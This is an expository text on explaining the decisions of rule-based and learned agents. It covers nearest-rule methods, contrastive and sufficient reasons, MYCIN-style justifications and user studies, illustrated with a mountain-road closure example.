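RIONA avoids false preconditions by building its rules after it has seen the present case. Góra, Skowron and Wojna (2023), in *Explainability in RIONA Algorithm Combining Rule Induction and Instance-Based Learning*, describe how it works when all the features are numbers:

1. Find the *k* past cases nearest to the present one. To measure distance, divide the difference in each feature by that feature's range in the training data and add up the results.
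2. For each neighbour, build a rule that recommends the neighbour's action. For every feature, its precondition is the interval between the neighbour's value and the present one.
3. Discard the rule if it covers another neighbour with a different action.
4. Count the neighbours whose rules survive, and choose the action with the most.

Every precondition is true of the present case, because each interval includes the present value. Suppose the three mornings nearest to morning B were these:

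| Snow | Wind | Warming | Right action | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 cm | 42 km/h | 4 °C | Close | 0.07 |
| 25 cm | 40 km/h | 3 °C | Restrict | 0.30 |
| 20 cm | 38 km/h | 2 °C | Restrict | 0.47 |

A simple vote among the neighbours would favour restricting traffic, two to one. RIONA instead recommends closing. The rule built from the second morning covers 25–40 cm of snow, 40–45 km/h of wind and 3–4 °C of warming. The first morning lies inside all three intervals, but the right decision that morning was to close, so RIONA discards the rule. It discards the rule from the third morning for the same reason, which leaves only the rule for closing.

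Góra and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the same answer as a much slower one, which generates every rule that is consistent and maximally general in the neighbourhood. A consistent rule covers no case with a different action, and a maximally general one can't become any wider without losing its consistency. The slower procedure scores each action *v* by

LocStrength(*v*) = |⋃ (support set of *r* ∩ *N*)|

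where *N* is the set of neighbours, a rule's support set contains the training cases it covers, and the union runs over the rules *r* that cover the present case and recommend *v*. In words, it counts the neighbours covered by at least one such rule.

To prove this, we first consider the case where the small rule between the present case and a neighbour is consistent. We can widen its intervals one at a time, stopping each one before it covers a contrary case, to get a maximally general rule that covers both cases. If the small rule does cover a contrary case, so does every rule that covers both cases, because such a rule must also cover everything between them.

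RIONA's behaviour depends on the number of neighbours, *k*. With *k* = 1 it copies the nearest case, and with all the training cases as neighbours it becomes an ordinary rule-based classifier.

RIONA could explain its advice by showing the manager the small rule, but "snow between 36 and 40 cm, wind between 42 and 45 km/h and warming of 4 °C" mostly repeats the day's measurements. Góra and colleagues prefer the maximally general rules, which they expect people to understand easily. The example has at least three such rules, "snow over 25 cm", "wind over 40 km/h" and "warming over 3 °C", each of which is enough to separate the first morning from the other two. All three apply to morning B and recommend closing, but they give the manager three different reasons and are based on only three past mornings.

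### Measuring how close a rule is

The road agent uses neither stretched rules nor neighbours, but follows the closest matching rule. Counting doesn't settle which rule that is, so the agent needs a measure that takes account of how far each precondition misses. A natural choice is

distance = Σ shortfall / scale

where the sum runs over the preconditions that fail. The shortfall is how far the measurement is from meeting the precondition, and the scale makes centimetres, kilometres per hour and degrees comparable. A rule that fires has a distance of zero.

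One possible scale is the feature's range, as in RIONA. Suppose the range is 100 cm for snow, 100 km/h for wind and 10 °C for warming. Another is the standard deviation, which measures how much a feature typically varies around its average. Suppose this is 20 cm, 10 km/h and 4 °C. Morning B then looks like this:

| Rule | Action | Misses by | Distance (range) | Distance (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
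| R1 | Close | 5 km/h of wind | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| R2 | Close | 1 °C of warming | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| R3 | Restrict | 10 cm of snow, 5 km/h of wind | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| R4 | Open | 30 cm of snow | 0.30 | 1.5 |

With the same weather and the same rules, the agent recommends closing the road in both cases but gives different reasons. With scaling by range, R1 is the closest rule and the agent cites the wind. With scaling by standard deviation, R2 is closest and the agent cites the warming. The designer chose the scale, probably without thinking of it as a choice about explanations, and the manager can't see that choice in the message.

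Neither scale is inherently correct. A range depends on the highest and lowest readings recorded, so if a faulty thermometer had widened the range of warming from 10 °C to 25 °C, the distance of R2 would fall to 0.04 and it would replace R1 as the closest rule. A standard deviation is less sensitive to a single reading, but it still measures how much the weather varies, not how dangerous it is. Ideally, one unit of distance would mean the same loss of safety for every feature, and someone who knows the road would have to estimate that.

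The length of a rule also affects how close it comes to fitting. Adding up shortfalls favors short rules, because each precondition can add to the distance. Counting the preconditions that hold favors long rules, so a rule with seven of its ten preconditions met scores higher than one with two of three met, even though three of its preconditions fail instead of one.

### A rule that decided and a rule looked up afterwards

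So far, the closest rule has chosen the action. The software can also let something else choose the action and then look for the closest rule to explain it. The message may look identical in both cases, but the rule shows how the decision was made only if it produced the advice.

Suppose the road agent had a default rule that restricts traffic. That rule would determine the advice on morning B. If the software then searched for the closest rule with the same action, it would find R3, and the manager would read that she should restrict traffic because snow is under 30 cm and wind is at least 50 km/h. Both conditions are false that morning, and R3 had nothing to do with the advice. Such a search will always find a rule to show, as long as each action has at least one.

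If the software searches all the rules, it finds R1, which recommends closing. This disagreement is worth showing to the manager, because she can then see that the advice came from the default and that the nearest specific rule contradicts it. Searching only the rules that agree with the advice would hide the disagreement.

SAMUEL's method lies in between. It uses match scores to shortlist rules, then chooses an action based on strength and chance. If the draw favours R4 on morning B, "R4 was among the closest rules" is true, but it doesn't explain why the agent preferred opening to closing. A complete trace would include the bids and show that the agent drew at random.

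With stretching, the advice comes from the shortened rule, so the software should show "if snow is at least 30 cm, close" rather than R1, which did not fire. R1 is useful as background because it shows the manager that the agent usually also requires strong wind.

### Thresholds that do not decide

Even when the closest rule did choose the action, its preconditions can mislead the manager about what the advice depends on. When R1 fires, she can take 50 km/h as the wind speed at which it stops applying, but if R1 is only the closest rule, crossing 50 km/h just raises its distance above zero.

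On a morning with 40 cm of snow and warming of 2 °C, R2 misses by 3 °C, so its distance scaled by range is 0.30. If the wind is under 50 km/h, R4 misses only on snow, by 30 cm, so its distance is also 0.30. R1's distance rises by 0.01 for every km/h the wind falls below 50, so R1 remains the closest rule until the wind drops to 20 km/h. At any speed from 21 to 49 km/h, the agent recommends closing the road and prints a threshold of 50. Below 20 km/h, R2 and R4 tie for closest, and the agent has to choose between closing and opening.

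On morning B, the wind makes no difference to the advice. The warming is 4 °C, so R2 has a distance of 0.10 whatever the wind speed, and R4 never comes closer than 0.30. If the wind dropped to zero, R2 would take over from R1 and the agent would still recommend closing. Suppose the manager remembers that the wind gauge has been reading too high since Sunday. She sees that the agent cites the wind, concludes that the real wind is even further from 50 km/h and opens the road. The agent showed her the rule that decided its advice, and she read it correctly, but it led her to reject the advice for a reason that doesn't affect it.

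There are two sufficient reasons for closing on morning B, each combining the snow with one of the other measurements. With 40 cm of snow, the agent recommends closing if the wind is 45 km/h, whatever the warming is, or if the warming is 4 °C, whatever the wind is. The software has to compare the distances of all four rules to find these reasons, because no single rule contains them.

### When the closest rule is far away

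Some rule is always closest, even to a very unusual case. Suppose the wind gauge has iced up and reads 0 km/h on a morning with 40 cm of snow and warming of 1 °C. Scaled by range, the distances are 0.50 for R1, 0.40 for R2, 0.60 for R3 and 0.30 for R4. The agent recommends opening the road because R4 is closest, even though R4 is meant for mornings with less than 10 cm of snow. If the distances were scaled by standard deviation instead, R2 would be closest at 1.0, ahead of R4 at 1.5, and the agent would recommend closing the road. The choice of scale can therefore change the advice as well as the reason for it.

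The obvious safeguard is for the agent to abstain when no rule is within a maximum distance. With a limit of 0.20 on the range scale, it would still advise the manager on morning B, where R1 is 0.05 away, but not on the morning with the frozen gauge. Zhang and Michalski build a similar limit into the rules themselves. Their method for learning concepts with vague boundaries gives every condition a weight and every rule a threshold, so that a rule can cover less typical cases by partial matching.

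To set the limit, a designer could check how often the closest rule gave the right advice at each distance on past mornings when no rule fired. If it was reliable up to 0.20 and little better than guessing beyond that, 0.20 would be a sensible limit. The limit will be least certain for rare situations, because there are few such mornings to check. With a strict limit, the manager will get no advice on some mornings when the closest rule would have been right.

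An honest message for morning B has to admit that no rule fits, and separate the precondition that holds from the one that doesn't:

> No rule fits today exactly. The closest rule recommends closing the road. It requires at least 30 cm of snow (today has 40 cm) and wind of at least 50 km/h (today's is 45 km/h, 5 km/h too low). The next closest rule also recommends closing the road and misses by 1 °C of warming. The closest rule with different advice recommends restricting traffic and misses by 10 cm of snow and 5 km/h of wind.

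The runner-up shows the manager that the advice does not depend on the wind, which she could not have learned from R1. If the runner-up recommended a different action and were almost as close, she would know that the agent had barely preferred one action to the other. The distances are less helpful to her, since 0.05 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the scale, but the software needs them to decide whether to show any advice.

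### A legal system that asks for missing facts

*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps police and other law enforcement agencies check whether they may process or share personal data under European law. The system reports the unmet conditions of the nearest rules but does not base its advice on those rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the legal texts, so the system is not a learned policy, but it too can meet cases that no rule fits exactly.

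Each legal article becomes two rules. An applicability rule checks whether the article concerns the situation, and a compliance rule checks whether the situation meets the article's conditions. If no article applies, the system tells the user that the situation is outside the scope of the regulations. If some articles apply but the situation doesn't meet the conditions of any of them, the result is "undecided". The system then finds the applicable rules that came closest to being met, asks the user for the missing facts, and starts again with those facts. If there is still no answer, or the user has nothing to add, the case stays undecided.

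Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, for example, allows agencies to process sensitive data such as health records only where this is strictly necessary and there are safeguards for the person's rights. One of three grounds must also apply: the law authorises the processing, the processing protects someone's vital interests, or the person has made the data public. An officer might describe a request without saying whether the processing is strictly necessary or which of the three grounds applies.

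Bouche-Pillon and colleagues consider two ways to measure closeness. The simpler one checks a rule's conditions in order, stops at the first decisive failure and ranks the rules by how far the check got. They point out that this can rank rules badly. If one ten-condition rule fails only its second condition and another fails its last three, the check gets further with the rule that has three failures and ranks it as closer. With this method, the officer would also get a question only about necessity at first, and would learn of the missing ground after a second run.

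FURIA's stretching also stops at the first failure, and has a similar weakness. If the algorithm had learned R1's wind precondition before its snow precondition, stretching would have removed both on morning B. Hühn and Hüllermeier defend the order on the grounds that their algorithm picks the most informative conditions first. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues note that legal articles tend to go from general conditions to more precise ones, but don't think this is enough for complex rules.

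Their better method removes the failed conditions from the rule, checks what remains and repeats until the rest holds. This divides the rule into the largest part that the situation satisfies and a full list of what is missing, so the officer can supply everything at once. The software also has to remove conditions that depend on a failed one. For instance, if the user does not belong to an agency, it makes no sense to ask whether that agency has jurisdiction.

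A default rule can stop this process from starting. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues add one that prohibits processing sensitive data, with article 10 as the exception. Under their algorithm, a request that fails article 10 would then satisfy the default and be classed as prohibited instead of undecided. The system would give the officer that answer without asking for the facts that might have changed it.

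The road agent could use the same list of met and missed conditions, but asking for more information would help it less often. In the legal system, a condition may fail only because the user left something out. On morning B the agent already has all three measurements, and the wind is at 45 km/h unless a gauge is wrong. The manager could send someone to measure it again at the top of the pass, but if the reading is correct, the agent still has to choose between following a rule that doesn't quite fit and giving no advice. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues chose to have their system give none, which suits a legal question that can wait for an expert better than a road that has to be open or closed by seven. They have tested the system only as a proof of concept, so nobody yet knows how often users can supply the missing facts.

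## Why this action rather than another

On morning A, the agent recommends closing the road because snow is at least 30 cm and wind is at least 50 km/h. Suppose the manager had planned to restrict traffic and wants to know why the agent didn't recommend that. She can't learn this from the list of preconditions. R3, the rule for restricting traffic, also requires wind of at least 50 km/h, so the wind condition fits her plan equally well. Only the snow distinguishes the two actions. With less than 30 cm of snow and the same wind, R3 would have fired.

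If she had planned to open the road, she would need a different answer. R4 requires less than 10 cm of snow and wind under 50 km/h, and morning A meets neither condition. Less snow alone would not be enough, because R3 would then fire. Lighter wind alone would not be enough for R4 either, with 40 cm of snow on the road. The agent could answer her two questions like this:

> Close rather than restrict, because snow is at least 30 cm (today 40 cm).

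> The advice is to close rather than open, because opening requires snow under 10 cm (today 40 cm) and wind under 50 km/h (today 60 km/h).

### What would have to differ

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this action rather than that one?" by stating what would have to differ. Izza and colleagues define it with the same notation as a sufficient reason, where *v* is the present case and *a*(*x*) the advice in any case *x*. A set *C* of features can change the advice if

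there is a possible case *x* such that *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* not in *C*, and *a*(*x*) ≠ *a*(*v*)

A set of features *C* is a contrastive explanation if the advice can change when only the features in *C* take new values and all others keep today's values. *C* must also be minimal, meaning that the advice could not be changed this way if any one feature were removed from *C*.

This definition accepts a change to any other advice. To ask about one particular action, we replace the last condition with, for example, *a*(*x*) = "restrict", an adaptation that *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) calls simple. If we count only mornings on which some rule fires, the contrastive explanation on morning A is {snow} for restricting and {snow, wind} for opening. The sets don't include thresholds, so the software has to add them to the message.

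### How the two kinds of explanation fit together

A sufficient reason fixes the advice, so changing only the features outside it can't change the advice. Every sufficient reason therefore shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation.

A hitting set of a collection of feature sets contains at least one feature from every set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any of its features would leave it with none from at least one of those sets. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

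Morning B, when the agent followed the closest rule, is a small example. The distances are again scaled by range.

| Kind of explanation | Sets of features |
|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons for closing | {snow, wind} and {snow, warming} |
| Contrastive explanations | {snow} and {wind, warming} |

A set that hits both contrastive explanations must contain snow and one of the other two features, which gives the two sufficient reasons. A set that hits both sufficient reasons must contain either snow or both wind and warming. The morning with the frozen gauge had as much snow as morning B, but its lower readings for wind and warming led the agent to recommend opening the road, confirming that these two features can change the advice. Changing wind alone would not change the advice on morning B, so a faulty wind gauge is no reason to reject that advice.

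Izza and colleagues prove the relationship by contradiction:

1. Suppose a sufficient reason shared no feature with some contrastive explanation. We could then keep every feature in the reason at today's value while changing the others to get different advice. But a sufficient reason rules that out, so it must hit every contrastive explanation.
2. Suppose a smaller part of the reason already hit every contrastive explanation. The features outside that part would then contain no complete contrastive explanation, so they couldn't change the advice. The smaller part would fix the advice by itself, and the original set would not have been a sufficient reason.
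3. The same argument works with the two kinds of explanation exchanged.

For a question about one particular action, the matching set is a smallest set of facts that rules it out. On morning A, R4 can fire only if both snow and wind change, so either fact alone keeps it from firing.

The frozen-gauge morning differs from morning A only in wind and warming. Because of the gaps between the rules, a change in those two features can also lead the agent to recommend opening, with 40 cm of snow still on the road. This correctly answers "what would have to differ?", and it should make the manager doubt the policy.

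### Comparing paths in a tree

Contrastive explanations are easy to find in a decision tree. Take every path that leads to the other action, and list the features whose values today fail a test on that path. Then discard any list that contains a shorter one. In the small tree from the first section, morning A ends at the leaf marked "close". The other two paths look like this:

| Path | Tests that fail today | Features to change |
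|---|---|---|
| Snow under 30 cm, wind at least 50 km/h: restrict | Snow | {snow} |
| Snow under 30 cm, wind under 50 km/h: open | Snow and wind | {snow, wind} |

A decision tree can't have more contrastive explanations than it has leaves. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that software can find all of them in polynomial time, which means the work stays manageable as the tree grows. Software can't always find all sufficient reasons in polynomial time, because there can be far more of them.

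Contrastive explanations are also easier to compute for models other than trees. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* concludes that finding a sufficient reason generally takes more calls to a logical solver than finding a contrastive explanation. Software can therefore find the contrastive explanations first and use them to compute the shortest sufficient reason, which is often faster than searching for it directly. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) explains that this reason is the smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations, meaning the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each.

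### Putting the question to an agent

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, argued for answering both kinds of question in programs that react to a user's circumstances. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, credit Lim and colleagues with finding that these are the questions people most often ask of intelligent systems. They built PolicyExplainer, a visual interface that answers three questions about an agent trained by reinforcement learning:

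- **Why this action?** The software shows the path for the present state, merging repeated tests of a feature into one range.
- **Why not that action?** It finds the nearest state in which the agent would take the other action and shows the paths for both states.
- **When does the agent take this action?** It shows the paths to the three leaves that cover the most states with that action.

The paths come from a decision tree that imitates the agent. Mishra and colleagues deliberately overfitted it to the states they had, and report a fidelity of at least 99%. For two of their three agents, those were all the possible states. The third agent recommends HIV drugs from continuous measurements, and they used its 568 most important states. The tree's fidelity for patients who fall between those states is unknown.

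In one demonstration, a robot has room for two boxes but always delivers one before collecting the next. A user sees it roll away from a box and asks why it moved east instead of picking the box up. The two paths show that the robot moves on when it is holding a box and picks one up only when it is empty. The user can then ask when the robot picks up boxes and learn that it generally behaves this way.

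A user shown two complete paths must still work out which tests separate the two actions. Suppose the manager asked why the agent did not recommend restricting traffic on morning A. The nearest state in which it would recommend this might have 29 cm of snow and the same wind. For the small tree, she would see "snow at least 30 cm" beside "snow under 30 cm and wind at least 50 km/h". Because wind appears only in the second path, she might think that it separates the two actions, although today's wind already meets that test. The software could avoid this by marking the tests that fail today. The choice of nearest state also depends on how the software scales the features, as the choice of closest rule did.

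Ten computer science graduate students, none experienced in reinforcement learning, compared PolicyExplainer with an earlier method that answers the same questions in text. They saw three explanations of each type with each interface, all about a simulated taxi, and rated how easy they were to understand. Every rating for PolicyExplainer was higher than every rating for the text (*U* = 0, *p* < 0.005). With PolicyExplainer, they spent an average of 39.7 seconds on a "why" explanation and 58.5 seconds on a "why not" explanation, which contains a second path.

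The study is weak evidence that contrastive explanations help. The text version listed every possible condition, and several participants gave up on it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using pictures instead of words from the effect of length. Participants told the researchers when they thought they had understood each version, but nobody checked whether they had. Three HIV researchers also tried the system, and two commented that the questions helped them think through alternatives.

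### When readers want a contrast

In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (2023), Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues asked more directly whether people want the contrast. In their first experiment, 41 people played the director of a childcare centre and 42 played a sales representative at a telephone company. A decision tree predicted which children would get a place or which customers would leave. Participants saw background statistics, guessed the outcome, and compared two explanations of the tree's prediction.

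The basic explanation only described the path through the tree. The other version began with what a reader might have expected. For instance, children who already have good childcare usually go on the waiting list, and only 11% get priority. But the tree gives priority to almost all children with good childcare who are of average health and whose parents have challenging jobs.

| | Childcare | Telephone company |
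|---|---|---|
| Preferred the version with the contrast | 112 | 117 |
| Preferred the basic version | 45 | 78 |
| Liked both | 13 | 11 |
| Liked neither | 35 | 46 |

The contrast was most useful when the prediction surprised people. In the childcare task, participants who had guessed wrongly or couldn't decide rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning at 3.61 out of 5 with the contrast and 2.66 without it. Those who had guessed correctly showed a smaller gap, 3.61 against 3.20, and found more irrelevant or misleading information in the longer version. In the telephone task, people preferred the contrast only when the prediction differed from their guess.

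Length may account for part of the preference, since the explanations with a contrast averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29. It can't account for all of it, because the telephone group chose the basic version 20 times and the longer one 14 times when the outcome was what people would expect and the longer explanation only added that some feature had surprisingly made no difference. This suggests that the road agent should ask the manager what she had planned to do, and offer a contrast when her plan differs from its advice.

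In the second experiment, 89 people each played the role of three patients. A decision tree had predicted each patient's risk of a coronary event, and the participant's goal was to understand the prediction, change it or keep it. After reading the tree's path to the prediction, participants chose at least three of six follow-up questions. Maruf and colleagues combined these choices into a ranking of the questions for each goal, with 1 as the most popular.

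| Question | Understand | Change | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes would give a different prediction? | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Which changes would give the same prediction? | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Why not a different prediction? | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| What if one factor changed? | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Which factors does the AI use? | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Which factors does it not use? | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Even people who only wanted to understand the prediction preferred to ask what would change it. But each goal was paired with a different patient, so some of the differences between the columns may be due to the patients.

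Maruf and colleagues answer two similar questions, "why not?" and "which changes?", differently. One patient was a 57-year-old man at high risk, with high total cholesterol and borderline HDL cholesterol. To explain why he was not at low risk, the software followed his path through the tree and looked for the test at which the share of low-risk people fell most. It fell from about 60% to zero at the test for total cholesterol, so the answer named only total cholesterol. The answer to "which changes?" also listed raising his HDL to the optimal level. Either change alone would be enough to change the prediction, so each is a contrastive explanation. Every sufficient reason for the prediction must therefore include both factors, but the "why not?" answer left out HDL.

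Both experiments measured opinions, whereas van der Waa and colleagues tested contrastive rules on people's decisions.

### Changes nobody can make, and changes that don't help

Izza and colleagues point out that a contrastive explanation can also answer "how could I get different advice?" But the formal definition lets features take any value, including values nobody can bring about. For example, the manager can't slow the wind, though she can plough snow. The definition also holds all other features constant, although in reality changing one can change another, as when warm air melts snow.

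Maruf and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by leaving out changes to a patient's age or gender, partly to keep the answers short. This makes sense when the patient wants to know what to do, but it could hide the main reason when he asks why he is at high risk. The road agent should likewise include the wind when the manager asks why it didn't recommend opening the road. She can't change the wind, but she can check whether the forecast has it dropping by noon.

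A change can also alter the advice without making anyone safer. Suppose heavy snow on the road usually means heavy snow on the slopes above, and the agent learned R1 from mornings with a risk of avalanches. On morning A, the manager sees that the advice to close the road rather than restrict traffic depends on the snow on the road, so she has it ploughed down to 25 cm. R3 now fires and the agent recommends restricting traffic, but the slopes are as dangerous as before. The contrastive explanation correctly predicted the new advice, but the manager treated the snow on the road as the danger when it was only a sign of it.

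A change can also leave the prediction the same but do real harm. The software told the 57-year-old patient, "If you start smoking, it would result in the same prediction for you". This is true of the tree, because his path to "high risk" doesn't test smoking. It also told him that becoming diabetic would make no difference, because including diabetes had not made the tree more accurate. He would be wrong to take either statement as medical advice. A safer wording would be "the program would still put you in the high-risk group, but smoking could raise your risk further".

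## Why following the rule is a good idea

On morning A the manager knows which rule fired, which facts determined the advice and what would have changed it. She may still wonder why 30 cm of snow with a 50 km/h wind should close a road. R1 doesn't contain the reason. Its preconditions are a trace, which identifies the rule that produced the advice. She would also need a justification, which explains why following that rule is a good idea.

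Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations make a trace of an agent's decision more exact, but they don't justify the decision. If an agent closed the road every Tuesday, "today is Tuesday" would be a sufficient reason for its decision, but it wouldn't show that closing the road was a good idea.

### A medical adviser that recited its rules

Designers met this problem early with MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on treating infections. Its rules came from medical experts, and a physician could type WHY or HOW during a consultation to see them. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show how these commands worked.

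In one example, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN displays Rule 037, starting with three conditions it has already established, which concern how the organism stains, its shape and whether it can live with oxygen. It then prints the rest of the rule: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is definite) that the organism belongs to a family called the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY shows that MYCIN needs the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW shows how MYCIN established a condition. For the oxygen condition it brings up Rule 027, and for the stain it shows that the physician supplied the answer.

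MYCIN could do this because it kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. It moved up the tree when the user asked WHY and down when the user asked HOW. The wording came from the rules, since each of the 60 or so building blocks of the rule language had an English template. The rule on the screen was therefore the rule the program used, and premise 1 held.

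Scott and colleagues list nine kinds of explanation that such a program should offer, including how it made a decision, why it needed a piece of information and why it did not use another. All nine concern what the program did or is about to do, and none covers why catching an infection outside hospital should point to one family of bacteria.

### What the rules left out

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a program called GUIDON. He had expected to reuse the existing explanations and was surprised by how little they helped students.

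One rule tells the program not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under 8 years old. Clancey fills in the steps between the patient's age and the advice:

1. The drug settles in growing bones.
2. It permanently discolours the child's teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change, so the physician should avoid the drug.

MYCIN's rule included only the first and last steps of this chain. The missing steps matter most when a physician should break the rule. If an infection might kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, saving the child matters more than preventing stained teeth. A physician needs to know the chain to see this, because the rule alone doesn't distinguish this child from any other patient under 8.

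The rules also mixed medical evidence with other kinds of conditions, and MYCIN printed them all in the same way. One rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition is there only because the program assumes that children aren't alcoholics, but a student might conclude that the infection behaves differently in adults. Another rule has four conditions: the patient has meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the infection is bacterial and the patient takes steroids. The first three set the context, and only the steroids are evidence for particular bacteria. When Clancey set aside conditions of these kinds, the vast majority of rules had only one condition left.

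MYCIN's rules also left out strategy. The program asked about alcoholism before steroids because somebody had entered that rule first. Physicians have better reasons for the order of their questions, and a student needs to learn them.

Clancey supplied some of the missing knowledge by writing a program that relates each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The program's explanation for the alcoholism rule is that the patient may breathe in secretions, which carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and that an alcoholic is more susceptible to infection. The explanation covers only the steps that the patient's condition makes easier, so the reader has to infer the others.

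This general account can help even where the rules fail. Clancey recalls an outbreak of fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among patients who had not visited the valley where the fungus lives. Freak winds had carried the fungus to the city. No rule covered these cases, but an expert who knew how the disease spreads could make sense of them.

### Rules without an author

Clancey could recover the missing reasons because people had written the rules, but it was still hard work. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) reports that people who hadn't written the rules found them difficult to modify. Reorganising them into a new system, NEOMYCIN, took many hours of consultation with the experts who had written them.

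A learned rule has no author to consult. A learning algorithm keeps the test "wind at least 50 km/h" because it separated past mornings well or raised the agent's payoff. Anything that usually accompanies the real danger can do that. There are at least three possible reasons why R1's wind test might have worked:

- strong wind blows snow into drifts on the road;
- strong wind piles snow onto the slopes above, which raises the risk of an avalanche;
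- the road normally borrows a second plough from the next valley, which keeps it at home on windy days.

In the third case, the rule reflects only the absence of a plough, and the wind has no effect on the road. All three explanations fit the same past mornings, so examining R1 can't show which one is true.

The manager could ask an expert to suggest a reason afterwards, but a convincing explanation may be wrong. Medical students have long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Clancey notes that biologists have discredited this explanation, although it still helps students remember the rule. With a learned rule, the expert could also describe a real mechanism that isn't the reason the rule worked.

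Evolved rules are also difficult to explain because some of their conditions may have no purpose. In SAMUEL, random mutation can add a useless condition to a rule, and the condition can survive simply because it does no harm.

### Working out what the rules achieve

Gordon and Grefenstette (1990), in *Explanations of Empirically Derived Reactive Plans*, tried to justify rules that SAMUEL had already evolved. Their method first infers plausible subgoals, or intermediate results that would help with the task, and then explains how the rules trigger a sequence of actions that achieves them.

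For SAMUEL's plane, a plausible subgoal might be to slow the pursuing missile. If several rules in succession call for hard turns, and the missile slows down with each turn, the subgoal gives those rules a common purpose. A rule that prescribes a 90-degree turn at a certain distance looks arbitrary on its own but makes sense as one step in slowing the missile.

*Improving the comprehensibility, accuracy, and generality of reactive plans* (Gordon, 1991) describes a method that translates a record of the agent's actions into a more abstract language and looks for general strategies in it. The method uses explanation-based learning, which generalises from an example by explaining why it worked. It then turns some of the explanations into new rules and adds them to the original set to improve performance.

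This second phase offers a way to test a justification. If slowing the missile is what saves the plane, new rules designed to slow it should help in situations that the old rules handled badly, and the justification is weakened if they don't. Even if the new rules help, that shows only that the strategy is sound, not that the original rules worked for that reason. Evolution selected the original rules for escaping, and nothing in SAMUEL represents the subgoal of slowing the missile.

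### Finding the factors behind a decision

Debrief, the system in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994), explains a simulated fighter pilot's decisions without showing any rules. More than 6,000 rules fire in a typical run, so a full trace would be useless to a reader. Johnson also objects that such traces contain too many details of the program and too little about the reasons for its design.

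Suppose a user asks why the simulated pilot started using its weapons. Debrief proceeds as follows:

1. It recalls the situation in which the pilot made the decision. During the mission it has saved each important decision together with what had changed since the previous one.
2. It replays the decision in a copy of that situation, cut off from the flight simulator, to check that the pilot would do the same again.
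3. It removes one fact at a time and replays the decision. If the pilot now does something else, the fact was significant.
4. If the fact concerns a complex object, such as the enemy aircraft, Debrief tests each property of the object in the same way.
5. It reports the significant facts, along with what the pilot might have done instead.

Debrief needed seven replays of altered situations to explain the decision to use weapons. Two showed that the other aircraft mattered, and five showed which of its properties mattered. Debrief stores what it learns, so it needs fewer replays to explain a similar decision later.

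Debrief answered, in part, that the pilot had met its rules of engagement, the conditions under which it may attack. The user could then ask why the pilot believed that. Debrief replied that the other aircraft was hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically, and that a radar plane had confirmed the identification.

Removing one fact at a time can miss part of the reason. On a morning when the mountain road has 40 cm of snow, wind at 60 km/h and warming of 6 °C, R1 and R2 both fire. If we set only the wind to zero, R2 still closes the road, and if we set only the warming to zero, R1 still closes it. Only the snow appears significant, because without it R3 would restrict traffic instead. But the snow isn't enough by itself. With no wind and no warming, neither closing rule would fire, and the closest rule on the range scale would be R4, which opens the road. Johnson also mentions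 that Debrief may not detect when the pilot acted because some condition was absent.

US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried the system found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. They often wanted to question the statements in its answers, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs. He gives no figures, and these were early trials meant to guide development.

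Debrief produces a trace, though a much better one than a list of rules. The user can follow a decision back through earlier decisions and beliefs to what the pilot observed, but the trace doesn't explain why the rules of engagement require a second confirmation. That explanation would require the sort of knowledge that Clancey found missing from MYCIN.

### When the payoff comes later

Sometimes an action is worth taking because of what it makes possible later. On morning A, closing the road might be worthwhile mainly because the ploughs can clear an empty road overnight. The preconditions of R1 describe that day's weather, so they don't include this benefit, which comes the next day.

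People seem to explain an agent's actions partly by what those actions let it do later, even without prompting. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a study of 30 people who watched agents play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and attack. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw explanations based on the agent's situation and actions, and ten saw causal explanations. They all then watched new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action and explained it in their own words. In their 240 explanations, participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the situation. They next most often referred to time, typically by describing something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers for an attack.

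Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on the ground, the water freezes overnight, and somebody slips on the ice the next day. In the agent's case, the link of interest is the later action that the present one enables, called a distal action.

Their method combines a decision tree with a causal graph, which records how each action affects the situation and eventually the reward:

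1. Train a small decision tree to imitate the agent, with no more leaves than the agent has actions. If the agent already uses a tree, skip this step.
2. Follow the path to the action in question and collect the features it tests.
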